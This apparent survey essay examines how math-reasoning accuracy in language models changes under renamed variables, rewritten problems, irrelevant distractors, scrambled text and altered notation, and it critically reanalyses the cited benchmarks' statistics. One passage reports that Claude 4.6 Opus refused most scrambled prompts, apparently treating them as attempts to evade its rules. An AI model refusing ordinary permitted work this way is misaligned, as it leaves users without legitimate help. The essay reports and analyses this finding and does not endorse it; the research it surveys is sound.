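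Grading probably adds to the inconsistency. The grader was told to fail a proof for any gap or unjustified step, so two attempts with the same idea can receive different grades. The combined loss rate, averaged over the four renames, was 40.3% for proofs and 24.4% for calculations. Graders from three companies agreed on at least 49 of 50 solutions, but this only shows that they grade the same solution alike.

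### Harder and faulty rewrites

The rewrites lowered accuracy about three times as much as the worst renames. Hao and colleagues conclude that current models struggle in advanced mathematics mainly with carrying the plan of a proof into a new setting, not with changes of name.

When DeepSeek-V4-Flash compared the rewrites with the originals, without knowing which was which, it judged 487 rewrites harder and 27 easier. On the other 537 problems, the average drop was only 3.4 points for rewriting, compared with 2.0 for the most damaging rename. Models had fewer right answers to lose on these problems, where they solved 21.5% of the originals, but most of the gap between renaming and rewriting still seems to come from rewrites that are harder than their originals.

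Some rewrites are also faulty. Hao and colleagues print four that o3 failed after solving the original. One of the originals, from 1939, defines three series:

- u = 1 + x³/3! + x⁶/6! + …
- v = x + x⁴/4! + x⁷/7! + …
- w = x²/2! + x⁵/5! + x⁸/8! + …

It asks for a proof that u³ + v³ + w³ − 3uvw = 1. The rewrite changes the first term of u from 1 to 2 and asks for a proof that the expression always equals 8. No model could have proved this, because it is false. With the new first term, the expression equals 2 + 3u(x) + 3u(−x), where u is the original series. Its value is 8 at x = 0 but about 8.008 at x = 1, and it grows without limit.

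Two of the other examples are also doubtful. One original problem lets the solver choose between a question about determinants and one about quadratic equations. o3 solved the quadratic one, but the rewrite asks only about determinants. Another rewrite asks for the length of "the segment" between two points on a curve. o3 computed the straight-line distance and failed, because the intended answer was the length along the curve.

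All four examples are failures, so faulty rewrites are probably more common among them than in the dataset as a whole. Still, five o3 judges had to approve every rewrite unanimously twice in a row, and Hao and colleagues put the risk of a flawed one surviving at less than one in ten billion. That calculation assumes that the five judges make independent mistakes, which copies of one model are unlikely to do. (The renames avoid this danger, since a program simply substitutes one string for another.)

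*RePro* (2026) is stricter and uses proofs to verify its rewritten problems. Many models still lose accuracy on them, but some improve on particular problems.

### What the failed solutions look like

Hao and colleagues also compared each model's written solutions to the original and new versions of problems it had solved in the original. They replaced the variable names in both solutions with common placeholders, then divided the number of distinct tokens that appear in both by the number that appear in either. Two solutions that contain 200 distinct tokens between them and share 90 would score 0.45 for similarity.

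After renaming, correct solutions resembled the model's original solution more than failed ones did. The difference averaged 0.75 standard deviations and was in the same direction for all 72 combinations of model and rename. When the researchers compared the new solutions with an expert's solution instead, the difference was only 0.23. They describe the failures under renaming as self-inconsistency, because the model departs from an approach that had worked before.

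The pattern is clear, but it is weak evidence about the effect of names, because a wrong solution will usually differ from a right one whatever caused the mistake. Two attempts at the same unchanged problem, one right and one wrong, might well show the same difference. Hao and colleagues did not make that comparison.

When Claude Opus 4 failed a problem it had solved before, its answer was extremely short in 63% of cases if the variable names were misleading, but in only 1 to 2% if they were descriptive or unrelated. The researchers suggest that the model was giving up. If so, some of its failures came from not attempting oddly written problems rather than from mistakes in the mathematics.

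In another experiment, the researchers gave models a second try at problems they had failed. For each version, they took up to 30 failures from each of four models and asked the question again. Sometimes the prompt also included the beginning of an expert's solution, cut off at the first equation. Sometimes it included the beginning of the model's own correct solution to the original problem, with the variables renamed to match. The table shows the percentage of these problems the models then solved.

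| Version | Question alone | Own beginning | Expert's beginning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 26.7 | 31.4 | 44.1 |
| Unrelated | 22.8 | 30.7 | 41.3 |
| Misleading | 24.8 | 30.1 | 37.6 |
| Garbled | 23.6 | 22.7 | 35.3 |
| Rewrite | 15.8 | – | 23.3 |

When asked again, models solved about a quarter of the renamed problems they had first failed, so many of those failures were unstable. Knowing whether the new names caused the other failures would require the same figure for problems in their original wording.

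On renamed problems, the expert's beginning rescued 90 failures that the question alone did not, while the question alone rescued 28 that the expert's beginning did not. For rewrites the split was 15 to 6, which is not statistically significant, and Hao and colleagues conclude that this kind of help works for renames but not for rewrites. But the data do not show that the two kinds of failure respond differently, because the ratios are similar (3.2 and 2.5) and there were far fewer cases for the rewrites.

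If unfamiliar names had made a model lose track of a method it knew, giving it the beginning of its own earlier solution should have helped. This brought only a small improvement, which could be chance (p = 0.08). The renaming program may be partly responsible, since it sometimes damaged the text. In one problem with a variable called a, it also replaced the English article, producing "coefalpha randomly chosen point". The expert's beginning often revealed part of the method, such as the form of the answer or a good choice of coordinates, which would probably help with the original wording too.

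A small trial with o3 tested a more direct remedy, a prompt suggesting that the model change the garbled names back to clear symbols. The model solved 58 of 100 problems with the suggestion and 48 without it, but the improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.077).

### New variables together with new stories

Teachers who want a fresh version of a problem usually change more than the variable names. *MathRobust-LV* (Kirtane, Khanna and Relan, 2025) imitates this with 130 high-school competition problems. Claude and Gemini models wrote four versions of each problem, changing the story, wording and variables but keeping the numbers and answer the same. The researchers checked these versions by hand and tested 34 models.

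Accuracy fell for 28 of the models, and the average drop was 2.5 points. These are some of the results:

| Model | Original | New versions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.7 | 96.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.1 | 96.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 89.2 | 84.8 |
| Claude Opus | 75.4 | 72.1 |
| OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B | 75.4 | 63.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.4 | 24.2 |

Kirtane and colleagues had expected no drop, and they interpret the result as a sign that models rely on surface features. The evidence is weak for most individual models. Each problem counts for 0.8 points of the original score, so GPT-5's drop equals a single problem. The largest drops, of 9.6 and 11.5 points, came from two models with about 1.5 billion parameters.

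The test also doesn't isolate the effect of renaming variables, because other parts of the problems changed too. Kirtane and colleagues tested the edits separately on only one problem, about two dog walkers, with five runs per model. When they changed x to y, o1-mini, o1-preview, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini still got the answer right every time, but Llama 3.1 8B went from five right answers to none. Rewriting the whole problem hurt the strong models most, and the full test used that kind of edit.

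In one of their examples, a lottery player picks six numbers whose base-ten logarithms add up to a whole number. Qwen3-4B identified the same eligible numbers in both versions of the problem, then correctly counted four valid tickets in the original but only two in the new version. It had understood the new wording and made an ordinary mistake at a later step, which it could also make on a second attempt at the original.

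### Edits by mathematicians

Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, set out to find changes that mislead strong models on olympiad problems. They run a competition in which teams try to predict, from a model's internal states, whether its correct answer to a problem will survive such changes. To show that the changes work, they list nine examples of large drops. Seven of them keep the original answer:

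| Model | Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | New names | 60% | 20% |
| Qwen3.5 | Irrelevant information | 60% | 20% |
| Qwen3.5 | New subject matter | 60% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 | Typing errors | 60% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Typing errors | 60% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | Rephrasing | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Expert edit | 70% | 20% |

Each row concerns a single problem, and all four Qwen3.5 results come from the same one. On that problem, typing errors lowered accuracy nearly as much as new names did, so names do not seem to be a special weakness. The model failed the original version in 40% of attempts. All the percentages are multiples of ten, which suggests ten attempts per version. If so, a fall from six correct answers to two is not statistically significant. Štefánik and colleagues also picked out large drops, which weakens the evidence further. The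 results show that strong models can fail in this way, but not how often they do. None of these tests includes the strongest models of late 2026, and the most recent proprietary models tested are GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The expert edits are the most interesting for the dispute about conventions. Mathematicians write them using their knowledge of the problem, including the notation and unstated assumptions a reader normally relies on, without changing the answer. These edits could mislead a model that has learned the conventions more easily than one that has not. They might also mislead a mathematician, so a failure on one is weaker evidence of poor reasoning than a failure after x is renamed y.

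### Counting different kinds of things

A model can fail an advanced problem for many reasons, so *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (Ríos-García, Alampara and Jablonka, 2026) uses a much simpler task. Four models counted the items in a list, and only the kind of item changed. The items were addresses, chemicals, cities, people's names, phone numbers or emojis, separated by vertical bars and with no duplicates. The paper defines the semantic gap as a model's accuracy on its best kind of item minus its accuracy on its worst.

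The gap was 41 points for o3, 24 for Claude Sonnet 4, 14 for DeepSeek V3 and 6 for Kimi K2. The paper's headline figure of more than 40% applies to only one of the four models. The two smallest gaps may be noise. All the reported gaps are multiples of 1/80, so there were probably 80 lists of each kind. If a model counted every kind of item with 50% accuracy, the best and worst of its six scores would still differ by chance by about 14 points on average.

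For o3 and Claude, the gap is too large for that explanation, and Ríos-García and colleagues ruled out several others. The gap hardly changed when they told the models which symbol separated the items, or when they put a tag around each item. It also remained when they gave the lists equal numbers of tokens instead of equal numbers of items. Letting o3 reason for longer tended to widen it.

The researchers conclude that language models only approximate algorithms, and that how well they do so depends on the content. Their evidence supports this for counting long lists, at least with o3 and Claude. The conclusion carries over less easily to renamed variables, because an address contains numbers and several words while a variable is a single symbol, and because the models were counting without writing a program.

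Ríos-García and colleagues then gave the models a Python tool that could do the counting. Accuracy rose, but the gap widened. In this version the models had to submit the original list along with the count, so copying errors may have contributed to the wider gap.

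## Do irrelevant details mislead models?

Adding an irrelevant detail to a problem is a harder test than renaming a variable, because the solver has to recognise that the detail plays no part in the solution and ignore it. Irrelevant details also lower accuracy much more than new names do, by 40 to 60 points in some models. But a detail that seems irrelevant to the person who added it may look like a hint to the solver, so some of these failures may be due to flaws in the problems.

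### Two early experiments

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, credit the first demonstration to Freda Shi and colleagues, who added single irrelevant sentences to GSM8K problems in 2023 and saw accuracy fall sharply. Shi and colleagues filled fixed templates with facts such as someone's age, height or shoe size. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative LLM-Based Generation and Refinement of Distracting Conditions in Math Word Problems*, reprint one of the results. Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, and the question is how old Jessica is now. The added sentence states that twenty years ago Claire's father was three times Jessica's age. (Taken literally, this makes him 14 when Claire was born.)

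In the NoOp experiment, part of GSM-Symbolic, Mirzadeh and colleagues added irrelevant details that were easier to mistake for part of the calculation. In their best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice Friday's number, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis from Sunday's 88 and answered 185.

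The table shows percentage accuracy on the GSM-Symbolic questions, on the same kind of question with a distractor, and on harder versions with two extra conditions that affect the answer, such as a discount on large bills.

| Model | No addition | Distractor | Drop | Two relevant conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 77.4 | 15.3 | 94.0 |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 66.0 | 28.5 | 89.1 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 63.1 | 31.8 | 88.0 |
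| GPT-4o-mini | 91.7 | 54.1 | 37.6 | 72.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88.3 | 30.0 | 58.3 | 63.4 |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 18.0 | 62.7 | 37.5 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 41.1 | 16.2 | 24.9 | 5.5 |

The paper's headline drop of 65 points is the gap between Phi-3-mini's score on problems with a distractor and its score on the full GSM8K test. Measured against the same templates without a distractor, the drop is nearly as large, at 62.7 points.

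The last column rules out problem length as the explanation. If length were the cause, two extra conditions should hurt at least as much as one irrelevant sentence. But the irrelevant sentence hurt more for every model in the table except Mistral 7B, and the extra conditions didn't hurt o1-preview at all.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also remark that newer models declined more than older ones, but the older models started with lower accuracy. As a share of their starting accuracy, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 27B lost similar amounts (61% and 66%), while the strongest model, o1-preview, lost 17%.

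The researchers concluded that models "convert statements to operations without truly understanding their meaning". For instance, models often multiplied when a problem mentioned a discount, whatever the context.

### Facts that look like hints

Under the Communicative Math Hypothesis, the kiwi mistake can also be read as the model following a sensible convention that the problem's writer broke. School word problems rarely contain a number that the solver doesn't need, so a reader who knows this will look for a use for the five small kiwis. The word "but" also suggests that something should reduce the total.

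I think this explains the mistake about Oliver's kiwis but doesn't excuse it, because small kiwis are still kiwis and nothing in the problem suggests that he threw them away.

Another NoOp problem is less clear. Sourdough loaves cost $9 each and muffins $3, and the buyer purchases ten of each. The question is how much more the loaves cost than the muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The intended answer is $60, since giving bread away doesn't change its price. Both o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39. An "if" clause attached to a question normally states a condition that affects the answer, so the models' reading is strained but not absurd. A third problem gives the current prices of some school supplies and asks for Liam's total today, on the assumption that inflation has raised prices and the same goods cost 10% less a year earlier. o1-preview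 took 10% off and answered $261.90 instead of $291. The phrasing is odd, but the model was wrong because the question is what Liam should pay now, and the prices given are already current.

Distractors can also change the correct answer by accident. Yang, Li and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, write distractors for GSM8K problems and check them in several steps. In one rejected problem, Betty is saving for a wallet, and the supposedly irrelevant sentence adds $2 from her grandparents, which reduces the amount she still needs from $5 to $3. The checks were not very dependable, though. The explanation printed for another rejection refers to a three-digit serial number that isn't in the problem.

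A distractor can add work even if it doesn't change the answer. One of the examples the researchers gave GPT-3.5-turbo adds a $5 service fee for restaurant bills above $26. The bill comes to $25, so the fee doesn't apply, but the solver has to calculate the bill to find that out.

### Related facts and unrelated ones

Irrelevant details seem to mislead models more when they fit the problem's story, which suggests that models aren't only reacting to extra text. Yang, Li and colleagues tried to add distractors that fit, such as the number of slices in a medium pizza when the character buys only large and small ones. Llama 2 7B's accuracy fell from 62.0% on GSM8K to 40.2% on these problems, but only to 56.3% on an earlier dataset whose added facts were often off-topic, such as the humidity in a pet shop. The comparison is rough, because the same language model wrote and checked the new problems,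 so some of the extra failures may come from faulty problems.

Related context sometimes helps. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025), a study of factual recall, gave Llama 3.1 8B the unfinished sentence "In Argentina, people speak the language of", and the model favoured words like "love" and "football". It favoured "Spanish" when the prompt began with a sentence saying that Russian is the main language of Russia. The study also found that unrelated context slightly lowered the score of the correct word in most of the models tested. The related sentence helped because it made the question clearer. In a word problem the question is usually clear already, and a related number is one more number the model might wrongly use in the calculation.

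The best-known test of whether unrelated sentences mislead models is CatAttack, which Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues introduced in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (2025). They ran an automatic search for additions that made DeepSeek V3 fail, then tried the successful ones on DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. They inspected the problems that R1 got wrong and found that only 60% had kept their original meaning. From these results they chose three sentences that could follow any problem and tested them on 225 new problems. The table shows how many times more often each model erred with an added sentence than without one.

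| Added sentence | DeepSeek R1 | Smaller model trained on R1's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to save at least 20% of one's earnings | 1.7 | 1.94 |
| Cats sleep for most of their lives | 1.0 | 1.24 |
| "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" | 2.0 | 1.24 |
| Any of the three | 3.0 | 2.83 |

The abstract claims that the remark about cats more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. According to the results, it had no effect on R1 and a small one on the other model. The sentence that did double R1's errors proposes an answer, which makes it a misleading hint and not a piece of trivia. In the example given, Bob weighs 160 pounds, and the other answer shown is 171.43, close to the suggested 175. (The paper prints the two in the opposite order, as though the correct answer were the mistake.)

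The tripling in the last row is also weak evidence that the added sentences mislead models, because it counts a problem as failed if any of the three sentences produced an error. The model therefore has three chances to fail instead of one. R1's error rate without additions was 1.5%, so three independent attempts at each unchanged problem would produce at least one error on 4.4% of problems (1 − 0.985³). Rajeev and colleagues report 4.5%. For the smaller model, the same calculation gives 8.3% and the reported figure is 8.0%. Real errors tend to recur on the same problems, so chance probably produces somewhat lower rates than these calculations give.

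The additions also made answers longer. R1's answers were more than twice their original length on 16.2% of the altered problems, and o1's were on 9.9%. Answer lengths vary between runs, so chance probably accounts for part of the increase too.

### Three kinds of related distractor

Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar (2026), in *†DAGGER*, sorted related distractors into three kinds by the mistake each could cause. They added an average of 2.7 distractors per problem to Bangla versions of two sets of school problems, MGSM and MSVAMP. GPT-4.1 and then a native speaker with mathematical training checked that the answers stayed the same, which left 3,685 altered problems. The examples below add each kind to the problem about Mark's trees.

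| Kind | Example | Error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Related entity | Mark's neighbour has 9 trees. | 46–94% |
| Another attribute | Each of Mark's trees is 3 metres tall. | 24–81% |
| Event with no effect | Mark planned to plant 5 more trees but changed his mind. | 27–86% |

These are total error rates, so they include mistakes the models would have made without a distractor. The ranges are wide because the models differ greatly, but error rates were highest overall when the distractor was a fact about a related person or object.

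Ambiguity doesn't explain many of these failures well. A solver might wonder why the problem mentions small kiwis, but has no reason to count five trees that the problem says Mark never planted. The neighbour's trees are slightly less clear, since a loosely worded question about "all the trees" could include them. The human check should have removed such problems, though only one person did it.

The table below gives percentage accuracy for some of the models. The first three were given five solved examples and wrote out their steps, while the two Qwen 3 models are reasoning models.

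| Model | MGSM | With distractors | MSVAMP | With distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 38.4 | 13.7 | 53.7 | 13.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 54.8 | 26.3 | 60.7 | 28.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.8 | 54.3 | 72.3 | 48.7 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 82.8 | 62.9 | 78.2 | 63.1 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 88.0 | 70.5 | 81.1 | 66.9 |

The largest drop was 40.7 points, for Qwen 2.5 3B on MSVAMP. The reasoning models lost between 14.2 and 19.9 points, and wrote about five times as many tokens per problem as the others. Distractors made their answers even longer. Qwen 3 8B's average answer on MSVAMP, for example, grew from 1,802 tokens to 3,534. Al Nazi and colleagues capped these answers at 7,168 tokens, so some of the failures may come from solutions that were cut off before they finished.

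All of these models are small, with at most 12 billion parameters, and Bangla is probably not their best language. The size of the drops may not carry over to larger models working in English.

### Adding more distractors

Yang, Huang and colleagues varied the number of distractors in computer-generated problems from one to fifteen. The problems describe quantities that depend on one another, such as the numbers of supermarkets in different districts, and the distractors have the same form as the relevant facts. The solver therefore can't identify distractors by their wording and has to trace which quantities determine the one in the question.

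On problems that needed five steps, Grok-3-Beta's step accuracy fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with fifteen, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%. Step accuracy requires every calculation in the written solution to be correct, so a model that makes a mistake calculating an unnecessary quantity fails even if its final answer is right. Final-answer accuracy fell less. The problems use arithmetic modulo 5, where 4 × 4 = 1, which may explain why step accuracy was low even with one distractor.

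Distractors did more harm in longer problems. The researchers say the error rate grows roughly as m^δ, where m is the number of distractors. For Grok, they put δ at about 0.11 for two-step problems and 0.49 for five-step ones. The second exponent can't be right for the step accuracies above, because it would multiply the error rate by 3.8 between one distractor and fifteen, while Grok's error rate rose from 57% to 81%. The finding that distractors do more harm in longer problems is more believable than the exponents.

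Adding fifteen irrelevant facts also makes a problem harder, because the solver has to find the relevant ones among them. People become slower and less accurate with more distractors. A drop in accuracy here therefore shows a limit on what the model can keep track of, but it isn't strictly brittleness.

In *BanglaMATH*, Prama, Danforth and Dodds (2025) manually added one to four irrelevant details, each containing one number, to 60 problems from Bangladeshi schoolbooks. With two added details, the accuracy of both Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 fell by about 20%. With more than two, DeepSeek V3 did worse than Gemini.

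Their printed example shows how hard it is to write a truly irrelevant fact. Sentu has more toy cars than Mintu, and if Sentu gave Mintu two, they would have the same number. Instead, Sentu takes two from Mintu and ends up with twice as many as Mintu. So Mintu started with 10 cars and Sentu with 14. The first "distractor" is that together they had fewer than 25 cars. This is true, but it is a condition on the answer, and a solver can only find out that it is unnecessary by solving the problem.

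Gemini changed its answer to 6 and 10. This is wrong under any reading, because Sentu would end up with 12 cars and Mintu with 4. When the next versions added the price of a car and the hours the boys spent playing, Gemini correctly dismissed both facts but still answered 6 and 10. Both models' explanations include a remark that the previous answer still holds, which suggests that Prama and colleagues asked the versions one after another in the same conversation. If so, one early mistake could be counted several times, and the results don't isolate the effect of each added distractor.

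### Telling the model what to ignore

Shi and colleagues reduced the losses in their 2023 experiment by adding an instruction to ignore irrelevant information, and also by having the model solve each problem several times and taking the most common answer. The instruction helps test the argument about hints. Once told that some facts may not matter, a model that was only following the usual convention should stop making the mistake, while one that can't tell which facts matter should improve much less. However, their distractors were fairly easy to spot, and the improvement may not carry over to sentences like the one about the kiwis.

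Mirzadeh and colleagues tried to convey the same message by example, putting eight solved NoOp problems in the prompt, each with a solution that ignored the distractor. Llama 3 8B did no better, and Phi-3 did slightly worse. Showing them eight solved versions of the same question without the distractor didn't restore their accuracy either, though some weaker models improved a good deal. Misunderstanding the writer's intent is therefore unlikely to explain the whole drop for Llama 3 8B and Phi-3. The experiment doesn't show how a plain instruction would have affected GPT-4o or o1-preview.

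Solved examples that contain distractors can even make models less accurate. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant numbers to the examples in the prompt, such as the weight of some marbles when the question was how many there were. The solutions in the examples were still correct and the test problems were unchanged, but Llama 2 models with 7 and 70 billion parameters did noticeably worse on simple word problems. The smaller model also did worse on complex ones.

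Having a model write a program doesn't stop irrelevant details from misleading it. In the tests with new numbers, Python removed much of the drop in accuracy because it did the arithmetic. But Al Nazi and colleagues found that accuracy was lower with code when problems contained distractors. GPT-4.1 solved 64.9% of their altered MGSM problems and 63.2% of their altered MSVAMP problems when it reasoned in words, but only 56.0% and 49.6% when it wrote code. Nearly all the programs ran, but a program can run without error and still use an irrelevant number, for example by adding the neighbour's trees to Mark's.

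In DAGGER, the method the paper is named after, the model first lists every quantity in the problem, labels each one as relevant or as a distractor, and states how the relevant ones combine. A program then computes the answer. This raised GPT-4.1's accuracy to 69.2% and 65.2%, a modest gain over reasoning in words. The labels seem to help. On the MSVAMP problems with distractors, Gemma 3 12B scored 65.4% when the researchers trained it to use the full method and 60.4% when they trained it without the labels. The labels made almost no difference on the original problems.

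### How much of the effect remains in newer models?

None of these experiments tests the leading models of late 2026 on mathematical problems with distractors. The closest evidence is a test of logical reasoning by Qiu and colleagues, which included the recent open-weight models Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B. When all eight solved examples in the prompt contained irrelevant facts in a shuffled order, Gemma's accuracy on the hardest problems fell from 85.9% to 84.6%, and Qwen's from 87.1% to 86.6%. The accuracy of the older and smaller Llama 3.1 8B fell from 57.8% to 51.9%.

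This is an easier test than NoOp because the distractors were in the examples, not the question. However, irrelevant information did hurt Qwen 3.5 badly on the olympiad problem from the AIMO competition, though that was a single problem. In 2024, the strongest model tested, o1-preview, was already the least affected of the strong models. It lost 15 points, and some of the distracting sentences were ambiguous. Today's leading models probably lose less than that on school problems, but none of these studies measured it.

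## Do the notation and the wording of the instruction matter?

Unlike adding a distractor, changing a problem's notation or wording does not change its content. The same problem can be written in symbols or in words, with its numbers in a different format (one of the changes Han and colleagues tested), or with a differently worded instruction. These changes have little effect on the average accuracy of strong models, but they can still change the models' answers to individual problems.

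### Scrambled competition problems

In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) made the most drastic changes. They altered the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems in 13 ways, each of which a short program can undo. They told the models how to decode the text, except for double negatives, which need no explanation.

| Type of change | What happens to the text |
|---|---|
| Substitution | "Not not" appears before adjectives and numbers; words become their opposites, with a key; or symbols gain a wrapper, so that p becomes 3(p), also with a key |
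| Mixing | A second problem alternates with the first by line, by word or by character |
| Reversal | The sentences, the words, or the letters within each word run backwards |
| Grid | The text runs in a zigzag, around a rectangle, or back and forth along rows or columns |

Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Two open-weight models, Qwen3-30B and Nemotron-7B, lost 47% and 53%. Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52% because it refused most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols, so its figure doesn't measure how well it does mathematics. Golikov and colleagues suspect that the model's safety filters flagged the scrambled text as an attempt to get around its rules.

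Most of these changes test a model's ability to decode the text as well as its mathematics. Reversing or mixing letters breaks familiar words into unusual tokens. Qwen3 solved no problems when two were interleaved character by character. Gemini solved 99% of the 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth along rows, but 65% when it ran up and down columns. Qwen3 fell from 16% to about 1%. The mathematics was identical, so the difference must come from decoding.

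Decoding also uses up tokens. Golikov and colleagues stopped each answer at 32,000 tokens and counted unfinished ones as wrong. Nemotron-7B wrote an average of 27,000 tokens on the rectangle problems and got none right, so it probably reached the limit on many of them. Long earlier text may also reduce accuracy by itself. When a prompt contained several unscrambled problems, the open-weight models became less accurate on the last one.

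Scrambling a problem makes it harder without changing its answer, so failing the scrambled version isn't brittleness in the sense used here. The substitutions are much closer to an ordinary change of notation, and all the models handled them relatively well. This is more impressive than it sounds, because the wrappers break mathematical convention. In one example, 7(p) stands for p and 9(2) for 2, though a mathematician would normally read them as 7p and 18. However, the models had a key to the notation, which readers of badly chosen notation usually lack.

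### LaTeX, plain text and words

Mathematicians usually type formulas in LaTeX, a typesetting code in which one half is written `\frac{1}{2}`. *Dissecting Physics Reasoning in Small Language Models* (2025) compared LaTeX with plain-text symbols in physics problems and found almost no difference. Qwen 3 1.7B reasoned correctly throughout on 38.3% of the LaTeX problems and 39.4% of the plain-text ones. Llama 3.2 3B did slightly better with LaTeX (24.9% against 23.8%).

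LaTeX can cause more trouble in a model's answer than in the question. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) describes a test in which Llama 3.1 8B had to put its answers to MATH problems into JSON, a data format. Backslashes in LaTeX have a special meaning in JSON, and only 47.4% of the replies were valid. Measured accuracy was 8.5%. Revising the prompt to request plain-text algebra raised the share of valid replies to 77.9% and accuracy to 39.0%, so the low score was largely due to formatting. Even some valid replies to the first prompt may have contained damaged answers, because the `\f` in `\frac` means a page break in JSON.

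In *Representation Robustness under Executable Reasoning Constraints in Large Language Models*, Nath, Graf and colleagues (2026) presented each of 85 algebra problems from research on human problem solving as a story, an equation and a sentence describing the equation. In one story, George rides out of town at 20 miles per hour and walks back at 3, and the trip takes six hours. The matching equation is x(1/20 + 1/3) = 6. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had to give the answer without any working. Their accuracy varied between the three forms, though the researchers call the differences modest.

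Even these differences are hard to attribute to notation. With the equation, the solver doesn't have to translate the story into algebra. The story's question, "how far did he go", is also ambiguous. It could mean the distance out of town (360/23, or about 15.7 miles) or the whole trip (twice that), while the equation has only the first meaning. And a model had to give the exact fraction, so 15.65 would count as wrong.

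Nath and colleagues then had the models write Python programs. This changed accuracy significantly on the stories and the equations, but it didn't consistently narrow the gap between forms, and Llama 3.3 70B's gap grew. They define the gap as a model's best score minus its worst. That number can't be negative, so small gaps will appear even if the form of a problem has no systematic effect.

Models seem to read the structure of a formula more reliably than its letters. *How Well Can LLMs Verbalize Mathematical Formulas?* (2026) tested how well models put formulas into words. The models scored higher on formulas with fractions, exponents and sums than on variable names, capitals and Greek letters. But the score measures overlap with a reference wording, so a model could lose marks for writing "K" instead of "capital K" even if it read the formula correctly.

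### Unfamiliar symbols

A model that has learned the usual symbols may do worse with unusual ones, but the effect is small when the symbols are only letters for variables. *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (2025) tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen on problems whose solutions are expressions such as x × (y/60). Reversing the usual order of the letters, to give y × (x/60), lowered accuracy by about three points, and random letters lowered it by another two. Renaming variables in Putnam problems causes losses of about the same size.

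Symbols for operations carry more information. *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025) used ten puzzles about number systems in which the solver has to work out unstated operations, like the addition in "twenty three". Writing in the operations with familiar symbols such as + improved results significantly, except for o1-mini, which already scored near the maximum. However, a plus sign also shows the solver which operation to use, so the gain isn't due to notation alone.

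Models can also use new symbols if the prompt defines them. An arithmetic task in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) chains together several invented operators, one of which means a − b if the product ab is positive and a + b otherwise. A common mistake was to leave out one of the chained operations even though the model had understood how the chain worked, so the difficulty in those cases was keeping track of a long calculation.

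### Extra symbols in university mathematics

Shalyt, Elimelech and Kaminer (2025), in *ASyMOB*, ran a much larger test of symbolic mathematics. They started from 100 university-level problems with almost no words, such as integrals, limits and differential equations, and built a set of 35,368. They made three main kinds of change:

- **Symbolic:** extra letters, so that ∫x²eˣ dx becomes ∫x²e^(Fx) dx. The method is still integration by parts, but the solver has to carry F through to the answer.
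- **Numeric:** numbers of up to ten digits in place of the extra letters.
- **Equivalence:** expressions equal to 1 in place of the extra letters, such as sin²(−Fx) + cos²(Fx).

The table shows the percentage of problems solved without running code. SymPy, in the last row, is a conventional algebra program.

| Solver | Original | Symbolic | Numeric | Equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95 | 75.9 | 72.6 | 84.7 |
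| o4-mini | 95 | 71.8 | 78.1 | 79.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 94 | 78.8 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79 | 64.7 | 64.8 | 38.7 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 78 | 64.2 | 59.5 | 39.2 |
| GPT-4o | 40 | 34.5 | 32.3 | 9.3 |
| SymPy | 100 | 56.7 | 65.2 | 21.9 |

Shalyt and colleagues suggest that the drops show reliance on memorised patterns. SymPy's results cast some doubt on this, because it follows fixed rules and has no training text to memorise, yet its score fell more than most of the models' scores did. Its perfect score on the originals is partly due to selection, since the researchers used algebra software to check those problems. But its failures on the changed versions suggest that many of those versions are harder than the originals.

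The columns also mix the problems in different proportions. The researchers tried every combination of the added letters, so an original with five letters produced 31 symbolic versions, while one with two produced three. If the originals with more letters were harder to begin with, the symbolic scores would be lower for that reason alone.

The purest change of notation in the set replaces every added letter with 1, so that eˣ might become e^(1·x). This made some expressions only 3 to 4% longer, but in some cases it cut success by half or more. Multiplying by 1 adds no real mathematical difficulty, so these cases are much better evidence of brittleness than the averages in the table.

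Across the whole set, the strongest models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, o4-mini and DeepSeek R1) kept 82 to 83% of their original accuracy, while GPT-4.1 kept 62% and GPT-4o kept 42%.

### The layout and wording of prompts

Much of the concern about prompts goes back to Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They kept the words of a prompt and changed only its capitalization, spacing, punctuation and numbering, such as by replacing the colon after "Answer" with a dash. Across 53 tasks, the median gap between a model's best and worst results in ten formats was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B.

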